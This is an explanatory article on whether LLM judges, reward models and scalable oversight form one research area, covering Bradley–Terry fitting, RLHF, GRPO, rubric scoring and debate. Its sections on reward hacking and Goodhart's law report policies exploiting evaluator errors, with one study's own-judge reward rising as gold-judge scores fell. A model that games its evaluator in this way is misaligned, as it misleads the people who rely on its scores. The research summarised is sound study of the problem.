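# LLM judges, reward models and scalable oversight: one research area or several?

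## What LLM judges, reward models and scalable oversight are

Large language models (LLMs) write essays, legal summaries and medical advice, and no simple program can assess the quality of this work. People often can, but they are slow and expensive, so developers have language models grade the work of other language models. Researchers mostly discuss this grading under three names, depending on its purpose. They use "LLM-as-a-judge" when the aim is to measure a model, such as by ranking it against competitors, and "reward modelling" when the aim is to produce a score that a training algorithm can increase. They use "scalable oversight" when they hope the grading will help people supervise systems whose work they could not check unaided. Researchers disagree about whether these are separate research areas or one area with several names, and some of the disagreement comes from the names.

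*LLM judge* describes a form of model, *reward model* describes a use for one, and *scalable oversight* describes a problem. Here, an *evaluator* is any model that scores or compares another model's outputs, however the score is used. An LLM judge is an evaluator in the form of a language model that reads an output and writes a verdict, with or without reasoning first. A reward model is an evaluator whose score serves as a training signal for another model, called the *policy* in reinforcement learning. Scalable oversight is the problem of reliably supervising AI systems that are more capable than their overseer. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes the aim as protocols that let a weaker system reliably supervise a stronger one. The difference in ability between the two is the *capability gap*.

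Some LLM judges are reward models, depending on what they are used for, but published work often ignores the distinction. In a footnote to *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) use "LLM-judge" to cover both reward models and LLMs-as-judges. Lambert (2026) treats "generative reward modeling" and "LLM-as-a-judge" as synonyms in a section heading of the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. *FairJudge* (2026) lists both model evaluation and preference-based alignment as uses for an LLM judge.

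### One question, two answers, three settings

An example from Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, helps show the differences. They asked two models what happens to the money supply when the US Federal Reserve buys bonds, then asked for three examples of how this affects the user's daily life. LLaMA-13B, a base model without fine-tuning, gave three nearly identical phrases about the money supply. Vicuna-13B, which the team had fine-tuned on conversations, wrote a paragraph each on interest rates, inflation and employment.

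In the first setting, an LLM judge compares the two answers for a leaderboard. The judge prompt for MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions, instructs a model to act as an impartial judge and weigh helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and detail. It warns against favouring an answer for its length or position, and asks for a short explanation and a final verdict of A, B or a tie. Given the bond conversation, GPT-4 preferred Vicuna's answer and called it relevant and accurate. This counts as a win for Vicuna, and results over many questions give a win rate. A judge can also grade one answer at a time, with or without a reference solution. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023) put a GPT-4-graded MT-Bench score on a public leaderboard, next to ratings from 42,000 anonymous human votes. People use the scores to draw conclusions about the chatbots, but the judging doesn't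 change either chatbot.

GPT-4's verdict doesn't account for an error in Vicuna's answer, though. The answer claims that mortgage rates may go up when the Federal Reserve buys bonds and drives up demand for them. Rates usually fall instead, because demand raises bond prices, and higher bond prices mean lower interest rates. Vicuna still deserved to win because the other answer was only three repeated phrases. The missed error therefore doesn't affect a leaderboard.

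Now suppose that both answers came from one policy in the middle of its training. A *scalar reward model*, a language model with an output layer that returns a single number, scores each answer separately. Say it returns 1 for the repetitive answer and 3 for the fuller one. The numbers have no meaning on their own. Developers usually train such a model on pairs of answers in which a person has marked the better one, and, as Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, set out, the fit follows the Bradley–Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons:

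$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the answers and $r$ is the score. A two-point lead corresponds to a probability of about 0.88 that a person would prefer the fuller answer. The training algorithm adjusts the policy to make fuller answers more likely. If the reward model's score does not reflect the mistake about mortgage rates, training also makes fluent mistakes more likely.

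An LLM judge can also serve as a reward model, and is then called a *generative reward model*. Liu and colleagues trained judges that give an answer a whole-number score from 0 to 9. To get a finer signal, they used the expected score, $s = \sum_x x\,p(x)$, where $p(x)$ is the probability the judge assigns to score $x$. A judge split evenly between 7 and 8 therefore gives a score of 7.5. Some developers also give the judge a *rubric*, a list of weighted criteria to check one by one.

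The defining feature of scalable oversight, the last setting, is that the judge is less capable than the models it oversees. For example, the judge may not know which way bond purchases move interest rates, while the models do. In debate, one of several protocols for scalable oversight, one strong model defends Vicuna's answer and another attacks it, pointing out that the claim about mortgages is backwards. The judge, who may be a person or a weak language model, reads both sides and decides. Recchia and colleagues note that debate works only if truthful arguments have a systematic advantage in persuading the judge. The verdict may be used to decide whether to trust the answer or as a reward for the stronger models, so a scalable oversight experiment can look like measurement or training.

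### From a score to a changed model

The standard way to turn scores into behaviour is *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. Lambert describes three steps. Developers first teach a language model to answer questions by having it imitate good examples. They then collect human preferences between answers and fit a reward model to them. Finally the policy generates answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the policy towards higher scores. In InstructGPT, the OpenAI system of 2022 that set the pattern, the three steps took roughly 10,000 examples, 33,000 prompts and 31,000 prompts. The quantity to maximise is usually

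$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right)$$

The first term is the average reward. The second is a penalty, of strength $\beta$, on how far the policy $\pi$ has moved from its starting point $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The penalty is needed because the reward only approximates what people want, and optimizing for it too much makes the policy's outputs worse.

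Many recent training runs use *group relative policy optimisation*, or GRPO. The policy writes several answers to one prompt, and the algorithm compares each answer's reward with the rest of the group:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(\mathbf{r})}{\mathrm{std}(\mathbf{r})}$$

The result, the *advantage*, determines whether the update makes an answer more or less likely. With rewards of 1 and 3, the mean is 2, the standard deviation is 1, and the advantages are −1 and +1. Rewards of 1 and 9 also give advantages of −1 and +1, so in a group of two only the order of the rewards matters. Liu and colleagues sampled eight answers per prompt, and in a group that size the spacing between rewards matters too. In a group of any size, adding five points to every answer's reward leaves the advantages unchanged. GRPO therefore depends on *within-prompt ranking*, the evaluator's ability to order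 several answers to the same prompt correctly. An evaluator that could tell which prompts tend to get good answers, but couldn't order the answers to any one prompt, would be useless for GRPO.

Some tasks need no learned evaluator, because a program can compare the answer to a mathematics problem with the known result or run code against tests. Lambert and his co-workers coined the name *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* for training models with such checks in autumn 2024, and the method drove much of the progress in reasoning models that followed. Neither the bond question nor an essay can be checked this way, so reward models and LLM judges remain in demand for such tasks.

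*Reward hacking* happens when a policy raises its score by exploiting the evaluator's errors instead of doing the task better. It is a case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Researchers can detect reward hacking with a *gold judge*, a stronger evaluator whose scores they treat as the truth for the experiment. When Liu and colleagues used judges that give a score without reasoning first, the policy's reward from its own judge kept rising while its score from the gold judge began to fall. A gentler way to use an evaluator is *best-of-n selection*, which samples n answers and keeps the one with the highest score, without changing the policy's parameters. This still rewards the evaluator's mistakes, since the highest-scoring answer may be one that the evaluator overrated.

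*Meta-evaluation* measures how good an evaluator is, usually by checking its agreement with trusted labels. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. Lambert and colleagues' RewardBench pairs each prompt with a better and a worse answer and counts how often a reward model scores the better one higher, so guessing would score 50%. *JudgeBench* (2024) tests both LLM judges and reward models on the same set of answer pairs. All of these tests measure *static accuracy*, meaning agreement on a fixed set of outputs, whereas a policy in training keeps producing new ones.

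### Where they came from

Automatic measurement of text is older than the terms "LLM judge", "reward model" and "scalable oversight". BLEU, a score for machine translation from 2002, and ROUGE, a score for summaries from 2004, count the words and phrases that a generated text shares with a human reference. In the mid-2010s researchers began to use such scores as rewards. Gehrmann (2025) explains why in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*. Systems were trained to predict the next word but tested on something else, so it made sense to train them on the test score directly. The systems learned to produce high-scoring text that was not fluent. Metrics that compare meaning instead of wording eased the problem, which made it possible to use metrics for training as well as measurement. BLEURT, a learned metric from 2020, was evaluated in a public comparison of metrics that year, and researchers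 tried it as a reward in 2021.

Learned rewards also came from work on video games and simulated robots. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of clips one or two seconds long and asked which was better. A neural network learned a reward function from these choices, using the same Bradley–Terry formula, while an agent learned to maximise it. Christiano and colleagues compare the fitted rewards to chess ratings, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts who will win. People judged less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment, and about an hour of their time was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip. People kept comparing new clips during training, which stopped the agent from exploiting flaws in the learned reward.

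A year later, in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) turned the technique into a programme for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as their users intend. They cited BLEU as an example of a poor proxy that gives degenerate results when a system optimises it directly. They assumed that, for many tasks, judging an outcome is easier than producing it. For tasks too complex for a person to judge, they proposed using agents trained earlier to help the user evaluate later ones. In their plan, scalable oversight is thus a continuation of reward modelling. Debate dates from the same year.

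Researchers then applied RLHF to language models, first for tasks such as summarisation and later for InstructGPT and ChatGPT. In 2023 Zheng and colleagues coined the term "LLM-as-a-judge" in a paper about evaluating chatbots. Others had already tried the method, and they set out to study it systematically. One of their arguments for using GPT-4 in place of human raters was that RLHF, which relies on reward modelling, had already brought models like GPT-4 close to human preferences. Lambert reports that many developers soon began to use LLM judges instead of reward models to create and use preference data.

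### Three tests of a distinct area

Fields can share a history and still be separate, as chemistry and pharmacy are. AI-based evaluation could count as its own research area by having its own techniques, its own purpose and standards of success, or its own community and literature. It could easily meet one of these criteria and fail another, and much of the argument about it doesn't distinguish between them.

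To separate these areas by technique, we would need a method that depends on what the score is for. The remedy for position bias depends instead on whether answers are scored in pairs or one at a time. In one test by Zheng and colleagues, with two similar answers to each question, GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders only 65% of the time. Their remedy was to run the judge twice, swapping the order, and count a win only if both verdicts agree. A pairwise judge needs this remedy whether its verdicts are used for evaluation or to train a policy. A scalar reward model doesn't need it, because it scores each answer on its own.

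LLM judges, reward models and oversight protocols have different purposes, so they have different standards of success. A leaderboard judge succeeds if it ranks models as careful people would. A reward model succeeds if training with it produces a better policy. An oversight protocol succeeds if it leads a weaker judge to correct verdicts about a stronger system, and Recchia and colleagues add that the judge should do better than it would by simply believing that system. These standards may well favor the same evaluators in practice, but the definitions don't settle that, so it has to be tested.

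The community test is whether researchers read, cite and build on each other's work. Gehrmann says evaluation metrics and reward models perform the same task, but finds from citation data that the people who work on them mostly ignore each other. He thinks this is a mistake that leaves both groups with duplicate vocabulary and repeated errors. If he is right, two literatures can stay separate for years without a good reason.

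## The view that judges and reward models are one technique

Some researchers treat the LLM judge and the reward model as one technique with two uses. On this view, a language model compares answers, and someone decides afterwards whether to use its verdicts for a leaderboard or for training. In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) write that developers need judging at every stage, to reward a model in training, check its answers in use, and grade it on the final benchmark. They set out to train one general judge for all three. The view covers only technique, not whether the two uses share a purpose or a research community.

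### What the names track

In a footnote to the RewardBench paper, Lambert and colleagues proposed reserving "generative reward modeling" for cases where a language model's judgements help to build a training signal, and using "LLM-as-a-judge" for the technology in general. This rule fits the one-technique view well, because the name changes with the use while the technology stays the same. Lambert's textbook drops the distinction, but only for models that write verdicts, and it covers scalar reward models in a separate section of the same chapter. Liu and colleagues' broader usage includes scalar models too, but they describe it as a simplification.

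Other researchers draw the line between judges and reward models differently. Whitehouse and colleagues write that generative reward models typically get their score from a separately trained output layer, while LLM judges typically write the score as text. But *Generative Reward Models* (Mahan, Phung and colleagues, 2024) had already used that name for models with no such layer. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) sorts evaluators into LLM judges, scalar reward models and generative reward models, and ranks all of them on the same two benchmarks. Its judges are general-purpose models such as GPT-4o, and it lists J1 as a generative reward model, although J1's makers call it an LLM judge. In that paper, the name seems to depend on whether anyone trained the model to judge.

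With usage this loose, the names are poor evidence either way. The methods are better evidence, and they do have a lot in common.

### From scores to probabilities and back

To fit a scalar reward model to marked pairs of answers, developers minimise the Bradley–Terry loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\right]$$

Here $y_w$ is the preferred answer, $y_l$ is the rejected one, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns a difference in scores into a probability. The two answers about bond purchases, with scores of 3 and 1, give a probability of 0.88 and a loss of 0.13. If the scores are swapped, the probability drops to 0.12, the loss rises to 2.13, and training corrects the model much more strongly. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that the loss constrains only relative scores.

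An LLM judge computes a probability differently. Mahan and colleagues show a language model the prompt and both answers, in a format based on the MT-Bench judge prompt, and ask it to name the better one. A language model produces text in small units called tokens, and before producing each one, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. If the label for the fuller answer gets 0.66 and the label for the repetitive answer gets 0.09, with the rest spread over other tokens, rescaling the two to add up to one gives 0.88 and 0.12. These are the same probabilities that the scalar model computed from scores of 3 and 1.

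The conversion also works backwards. Mahan and colleagues invert the Bradley–Terry formula to recover a reward from a probability:

$$r(x,y) - r(x,y_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \log \frac{p}{1-p}$$

Here $y_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a reference answer and $p$ is the probability that $y$ beats it. A probability of 0.88 gives a lead of about 2, the same lead the example started with. A training algorithm built for a scalar reward model can therefore use a judge's probabilities instead. This is probably the best technical argument for the one-technique view.

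However, the two are not quite equivalent. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that every answer has one score, so if A beats B and B beats C, then A must beat C. A judge that compares two answers at a time may still pick C over A. Mahan and colleagues present this as an advantage, because their model can represent every pattern of preferences that a scalar model can, and others too. It is less clearly an advantage for training, because reinforcement learning needs one number per answer, and when preferences are circular, that number may depend on which reference answer the developer chose.

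### Training a judge

Developers can use a judge straight away by writing a prompt, or train it further on preference data. Mahan and colleagues tried both with the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Their simplest training objective asks for the verdict alone:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{GenRM}} = \mathbb{E}\left[-\log \pi(I \mid x, y_1, y_2)\right]$$

$I$ is the label of the better answer and $\pi$ is the probability that the model assigns to it. The Bradley–Terry loss is also the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the preferred answer. A scalar model scores each answer separately and computes that probability from the difference between the scores. The judge takes both answers as input and computes the probability by predicting a label. The training objectives are otherwise the same.

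A judge can also write out its reasoning $r$ before the verdict, and then the objective gets a second term:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[-\log \pi(I \mid x, y_1, y_2, r) - \log \pi(r \mid x, y_1, y_2)\right]$$

The model now learns to produce reasoning as well as a label, so its training data must include reasoning. Developers can give a model the right verdict and have it write a justification. They can also take reasoning from the judge itself, using a method called the Self-Taught Reasoner (STaR). The judge reasons about each pair, and the developers keep only the reasoning that led to the right verdict. Mahan and colleagues also used the reasoning that led to wrong verdicts. They paired it with reasoning that led to right ones and trained the judge to favour the latter using *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains a model on such pairs without a separate reward model.

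The test data came from UltraFeedback, a set of about 61,000 preference pairs. The untrained model picked the better answer 52% of the time when it gave only a label, barely above chance, and 68% of the time when it reasoned first. A scalar reward model (Bradley–Terry) and the judge trained on labels alone both reached 73–74%. Training only on successful reasoning left the judge at 67%, no better than prompting, while training on successes and failures together brought it to 73.9%. In this experiment, then, training affected accuracy on familiar data more than whether the model was a judge or a scalar reward model.

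J1 takes the idea further by training a judge with reinforcement learning. Nobody can check mechanically whether one essay is better than another, so Whitehouse and colleagues made pairs of answers where they knew in advance which was better. For 17,000 everyday requests, they had a language model alter the request and answer the altered version. That answer counts as the worse one because it responds to something the user didn't ask. For 5,000 mathematics problems, the worse answer is one with the wrong result. The judge reasons about each pair and names a winner, and a program gives it a reward of 1 if the verdict matches the known label and 0 if it doesn't. GRPO then updates the judge as it would any other policy.

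They dealt with position bias in the same way. Each training batch contained every pair in both orders, and in one variant the judge was rewarded only if it judged both orders correctly. On a benchmark of answers to mathematics, science and coding questions, the 8-billion-parameter judge trained this way changed its verdict with the order in 28.7% of cases, compared with 36.8% without that condition.

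Another variant of the judge sees a single answer, reasons about it and writes a score from 0 to 10. Whitehouse and colleagues had no correct scores to train it on, so they had it score both answers in a pair separately and rewarded it when the better answer got the higher score. Like a scalar reward model, this judge learns from pairs and scores answers one at a time, but it writes its reasons first. It is hard to say what else would make this a different technique from reward modelling.

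Training of this kind is now common. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, call reinforcement learning on checkable preference labels the mainstream way to train generative reward models. Liu and colleagues used a version for judges that give whole-number scores. Their reward falls with the square of the error:

$$r(s,\hat{s}) = \frac{81 - (\hat{s} - s)^2}{81}$$

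A judge that gives 4 to an answer whose correct score is 7 receives a reward of 0.89, and one that writes no valid score receives −1. The judges had already learned to imitate a larger model's reasoning, so reinforcement learning mainly taught them to finish their verdicts properly. The share of malformed outputs fell from between 5% and 10% to less than 1%. After training the judges with GRPO, Liu and colleagues used the same algorithm to train other models on the judges' scores.

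### Judges that label data for reward models

A judge's verdicts can also train a policy through a scalar reward model, as in *Constitutional AI*, which Bai and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in 2022. The developers write a list of principles, the "constitution". A language model answers harmful requests, criticises its own answers against one of the principles and rewrites them, and the developers fine-tune it on the rewritten versions. The fine-tuned model then produces two answers to each prompt, and a language model chooses the one that better fits a principle. The developers train a reward model on these choices, which replace human labels about harmlessness, and on human labels about helpfulness. Reinforcement learning then continues as in RLHF. Using a model's preferences this way is called *reinforcement learning from AI feedback*, or RLAIF.

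The model that compares the answers is what would now be called an LLM judge, a term that only appeared the following year. According to Mahan and colleagues' summary, Bai and colleagues found that more capable models were better at recognising harm, particularly when they reasoned first. Training on the AI labels made models about as harmless as training on human labels did, or more so.

Training a reward model on a judge's verdicts takes less compute than using the judge to supply the reward directly. The judge reads each pair once, while the data is being prepared, and a scalar model that takes less compute to run then scores the many answers that the policy generates during training. In this arrangement, the scalar model is a fast approximation of the judge.

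This also complicates experiments that compare judges with scalar models. GPT-4 produced the preference labels in UltraFeedback, so when Mahan and colleagues trained a Bradley–Terry model on them, they were largely training a scalar model to predict an LLM judge's verdicts. Their result is therefore better evidence of how well each type of model learns a given set of labels than of which type is closer to human opinion.

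Chen and colleagues used LLM judges in both training and evaluation. They had a large language model write structured evaluations of preference pairs, trained a smaller judge on these, and used its verdicts to train a policy with DPO. They then measured the policy's improvement by its win rates on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval, two benchmarks that rely on LLM judges. Swapping the labels "reward model" and "judge" in this set-up would not change any of the computations.

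### One rubric, used twice

Rubrics are a good test case, because developers use them for benchmarks and for training without rewriting them. The judge decides which criteria an answer meets. The score is the total weight of those criteria divided by the total positive weight:

$$R(x,y) = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, c_i(x,y)}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i}$$

$c_i$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion $i$ and 0 otherwise. Some criteria describe mistakes and carry negative weights. These weights lower the score but aren't included in the denominator, so an answer that meets all the other criteria and makes none of the listed mistakes scores 1.

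For the question about bond purchases, a rubric might give 4 points for three distinct examples, 3 for saying that interest rates tend to fall, and 3 for relating the examples to the user's daily life. It might take away 2 points for the claim that rates rise. The positive weights add up to 10. Now suppose that one policy writes four answers:

| Answer | Distinct examples (+4) | Rates fall (+3) | Daily life (+3) | Rates rise (−2) | Score | Advantage |
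|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats one phrase three times | no | no | no | no | 0.0 | −1.51 |
| Fluent, but wrong about rates | yes | no | yes | yes | 0.5 | −0.14 |
| Correct, but abstract | yes | yes | no | no | 0.7 | +0.41 |
| Correct and practical | yes | yes | yes | no | 1.0 | +1.24 |

For a leaderboard, the developer averages the scores. The policy gets 0.55 on this question, and if it averages 0.85 on a second question, its overall result is 0.70.

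For training, the developer passes the same four scores to GRPO, which subtracts their mean (0.55) and divides by their standard deviation (0.364) to get the advantages in the last column. Training then makes the two correct answers more likely and the other two less likely. The fluent answer with the mistake, which is much like Vicuna's, earns 0.5 on the leaderboard, but training makes it slightly less likely because the other three answers scored slightly higher on average. If they had been worse, the same 0.5 would have produced a positive advantage.

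In both cases, the judge read the same answers with the same prompt and ticked the same boxes. The two uses differed only in the arithmetic that followed. Someone who holds the one-technique view can fairly say that this arithmetic is part of the leaderboard or the training algorithm, not the evaluator.

But the arithmetic changes which of the judge's mistakes matter. If the judge scores every answer to the second question 0.1 too high, the leaderboard result rises to 0.75 but the advantages stay the same. So a judge that is good enough for one use may not be good enough for the other, even though the technique is shared.

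### What scalar models still do differently

The argument is strongest for judges used as rewards. It is weaker for scalar reward models, which differ from judges in several practical ways.

The most obvious difference is how much computing power they need. A scalar model processes an answer once and outputs a number. J1's pairwise judges generate around 500 tokens of reasoning before each verdict, and the version that scores single answers generates 300 to 400. Liu and colleagues found that a reasoning judge can need at least as much computing power as the policy it trains. They used 32 GPUs for the policy and 32 for the judge, in runs of about 120 hours. Their reasoning judges had at most 8 billion parameters, while the judges that gave a score without reasoning first had up to 14 billion.

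Pairwise comparison takes more compute than scoring answers one at a time. A group of eight answers contains 28 pairs, or 56 comparisons if the judge has to see each pair in both orders, whereas scoring them singly takes eight evaluations. Liu and colleagues mostly used single scores for this reason. Liu, Xu and colleagues suggest lightweight or cascaded checks where speed matters, so that a faster evaluator can do some of the work of a slower one.

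Scalar models also return continuous scores and rarely produce exact ties, whereas judges that write whole-number scores often do. J1's 8-billion-parameter single-answer judge gave both members of a pair the same score in 9.4% of cases on the benchmark mentioned above, and the 70-billion-parameter version did so in 13.7%. A tie between two models on one question hardly affects a leaderboard, but in GRPO, if every answer in a group gets the same score, the advantages are all zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. Developers can reduce the problem by averaging several verdicts, which takes more compute, or by taking the expected score over the judge's token probabilities, as Liu and colleagues did. The expected score makes a judge behave more like a scalar model, so this difference depends partly on how developers read the judge's output.

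Rubric scores and Bradley–Terry scores also differ in what they mean. A rubric score of 0.7 can be interpreted on its own and averaged across questions. A Bradley–Terry score has no natural zero, and the zero may shift from prompt to prompt because the loss only compares answers to the same prompt. These shifts cancel out when two policies answer the same prompts, so the policies can still be compared. But one policy's average score is meaningless by itself, which makes scalar models awkward for a public leaderboard. They work fine for GRPO, which only compares answers to the same prompt.

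Scalar models seem to differ most from judges in that they write no reasons, but this matters less if a judge's reasons have little to do with its verdict. Wang and colleagues measured how often judges' correct verdicts came with flawed critiques. The share was 26% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for one small model trained to judge. There was hardly any such mismatch on mathematics problems. The researchers' explanation is that bad reasoning rarely leads to the right number, whereas a judge choosing between two answers will be right half the time by guessing. They used another language model to measure how much the judges' critiques overlapped with critiques by people. A critique that identified a real problem the person had overlooked could therefore count as flawed, so the true percentages may be lower.

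Chen and colleagues found that reinforcement learning can widen the gap between a judge's accuracy on overall verdicts and its accuracy on individual criteria. They trained a judge that writes its own rubric, decides which answer wins on each criterion, and then names an overall winner. When they rewarded only the overall verdict, its accuracy rose from 72.8% to 74.9%, but accuracy on individual criteria fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. A judge trained this way begins to resemble a scalar reward model that also writes an explanation. When they added training signals for the rubric and the individual criteria, overall accuracy rose to 76.7% and accuracy on individual criteria to 65.8%.

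Even so, reasoning changes how an evaluator behaves on unfamiliar material. Mahan and colleagues trained scalar models and judges on the same labelled pairs of solutions to mathematics, coding and logic problems. On new pairs from the same source, the scalar models were slightly better, at about 94% against 90% for the judge that had learned to reason with DPO. On reasoning questions from RewardBench, that judge reached 87%, while the Bradley–Terry model, which is scalar, did worse than chance. This is a single experiment on one 8-billion-parameter base model, and which form leads the benchmarks has varied since. But it shows that the choice of form has consequences, which anyone who calls the two forms one technique has to allow for.

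### What a shared technique settles

Economists and epidemiologists both fit regressions, but they work in different fields. A shared technique makes it likely that progress in one area will help the other, but it can't show that the two areas have the same problems. The one-technique view is therefore a good answer to the claim that AI-based evaluation has its own methods.

Some methods, however, depend on what the evaluator is used for. Wang and colleagues wanted to reward a judge for sound critiques, but had human critiques for only some of their data. They trained a scalar reward model to predict the reward a critique would have earned, and used its predictions for the rest of the data, so a scalar model was training a generative judge. The scalar model's predictions became less reliable as the judge's critiques changed during training, so they kept retraining it alongside the judge.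 This makes sense when the outputs keep changing in response to the scores. It would be a bad idea on a leaderboard, because if the judge changed every week, last month's results couldn't be compared with this month's. The one-technique view doesn't easily account for this example, although retraining is arguably part of how an evaluator is maintained, not part of its basic design.

Some reward models don't fit the view at all. RewardBench includes chat models trained with DPO, which nobody had fitted with a scoring layer or prompted for a verdict. Lambert and colleagues obtained a reward from such a model by comparing the probability it assigns to an answer with the probability that its predecessor from before DPO assigns to the same answer:

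$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels out when two answers to the same prompt are compared. The earlier model is essential, since the average score of one chat model, Mixtral, fell from 82.2 to 64.2 without it. A chat model used this way serves as a reward model and orders pairs of answers as a judge does, but few people would call it a judge.

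Verifiable rewards lie further outside the overlap because they use a rule instead of a judge or reward model. The same rule can grade a benchmark and reward a policy, so measurement and training share a tool even more completely than they do with judges. If sharing a tool were enough to make one research area, the area would include unit tests and every other way of scoring an output. Most people who hold the one-technique view presumably mean only evaluators that have to learn or infer what a good answer is. Liu, Xu and colleagues limit their survey this way, excluding work that uses only rule-based rewards. They explain that learned evaluators remain necessary because rules need a known answer, and many rules check only whether the final result is right, without showing where the reasoning went wrong.

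The boundary is porous, because verifiable rewards now train many judges. J1 learned from a program that compared its verdicts with known labels, which Whitehouse and colleagues had only because they constructed each pair so that one answer would be worse. In mathematics, a wrong result shows which answer is worse. For everyday requests, they assumed that an answer to an altered question is worse than an answer to the original, but in some pairs the alteration may be too slight for that to hold.

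## The view that measuring and training are different tasks

A judge and a reward model can run the same computation and still do different jobs. People who stress this difference can accept that the technique is shared. Their concern is what happens to a score once developers train on it, so their claim is about purpose. The argument runs as follows:

1. A measure is useful only while its score depends on the quality it is supposed to measure.
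2. Every evaluator scores some answers too highly.
3. Training makes a policy produce more of whatever the evaluator scores highly, including the answers it overrates.
4. So after a policy has trained against an evaluator, that evaluator's score overstates the policy's quality, and people need a different evaluator to measure it.

This is Goodhart's law applied to evaluators. Few people would dispute that a measure has to be informative or that evaluators make mistakes, and Gehrmann thinks an unhackable reward model is probably impossible. Most of the argument therefore depends on how training affects these mistakes.

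### How selection inflates a score

Suppose that an evaluator's score is the answer's true quality plus an error, $s = q + e$. Measure everything from the average, and assume that quality and error are independent and normally distributed. Among answers with a given score, the expected quality and the expected error are

$$\mathbb{E}[q \mid s] = \frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_e^2}\, s, \qquad \mathbb{E}[e \mid s] = \frac{\sigma_e^2}{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_e^2}\, s$$

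where $\sigma_q^2$ and $\sigma_e^2$ are the variances of quality and error. If both variances are 1, answers that score 2 points above average are really only 1 point better than average. If training makes such answers typical, the policy does improve, but its score rises twice as much as its quality.

If a second evaluator with errors of the same size scores the same answers, its average score is $1 + \rho$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two evaluators' errors. The average is 1, the correct value, if the errors are uncorrelated, and 1.5 if the correlation is 0.5. If the errors are identical, the average is 2 and the second evaluator doesn't help. A second evaluator is therefore useful only to the extent that its errors differ from the first's, and using another company's model doesn't guarantee that they will. In a test on summaries, Gehrmann found that Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5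 agreed with each other more often than human raters did.

Real training can go worse than this model suggests, because it treats the size of errors as fixed however hard the policy searches for high scores. Gehrmann points out that an evaluator may match human preferences well in general but diverge from them on inputs it has rarely seen. Training can move a policy towards such inputs, where a higher score may even go with lower quality.

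But an evaluator that has been used to train one model still scores unrelated models that never trained against it as well as it did before. The argument shows that developers should hold some evaluators back from training, much as they hold back test questions, but not that building those evaluators takes different skills.

### Gehrmann's case against a merger

Gehrmann thinks metrics and reward models do much the same job, but he recommends against merging the two fields, partly because of Goodhart's law. He wants researchers to share their methods for collecting data and testing evaluators, and to try each new method on both fields' benchmarks.

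He also worries about a monoculture, in which everyone optimises for the same few benchmarks. He quotes a 2025 warning by Singh and colleagues that providers may overfit to a single leaderboard without really advancing the technology. In terms of the algebra above, if the same few evaluators supplied both the rewards and the benchmarks, their errors would be highly correlated, and nobody would have a good way to notice them.

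Gehrmann's remaining reason is that many reward models reflect one organisation's policies. A chatbot's reward model has to score whether the chatbot refuses the right requests, which depend on the product. A bank might want its assistant to decline to say where mortgage rates are heading, while a tutoring company would want a full explanation. Their reward models could then score the same answer very differently without either being wrong. Gehrmann concludes that such reward models aren't comparable, and he doubts the value of general benchmarks for them. Evaluation metrics, by contrast, tend to cover one narrow aspect of quality, and he thinks their definitions of it should be clear enough for other organisations to understand the scores.

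This last reason is weaker than it looks. Gehrmann himself notes that rubrics are making reward models more like specialised metrics, and that even a popular measure such as "hallucination rate" is defined in widely varying ways. Companies also have in-house evaluations that they never train on. How closely an evaluator follows one company's policies seems to depend on what the company wants from it, and this only partly corresponds to whether the company trains a model on its scores.

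### What each use demands

The two uses put different demands on an evaluator, even when one model could meet them all.

| Requirement | Measuring models | Training a policy |
|---|---|---|
| Comparability across organisations | Essential for public comparisons | Unnecessary; the reward can follow one developer's policies |
| Calibration | Needed when people read a score on its own, such as a failure rate | Gaps between answers to one prompt matter; a constant error often cancels out |
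| Independence from the developer | Needed if outsiders are to trust the result | Unnecessary; the developer is the only user |
| Cost per call | Can be high | Must be low |
| Resolution between similar answers | Modest, because results average over many questions | High, because the algorithm compares answers from one policy |
| Resistance to search | Needed if developers choose models by the score | Needed throughout, because the policy keeps adapting to the score |

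Scoring answers costs far more in training than in measurement. Testing a model on MT-Bench's 80 two-turn questions takes 160 scores. A training run with InstructGPT's 31,000 prompts and eight answers to each would need 248,000. At one cent per score, the benchmark would cost $1.60 and the training run $2,480.

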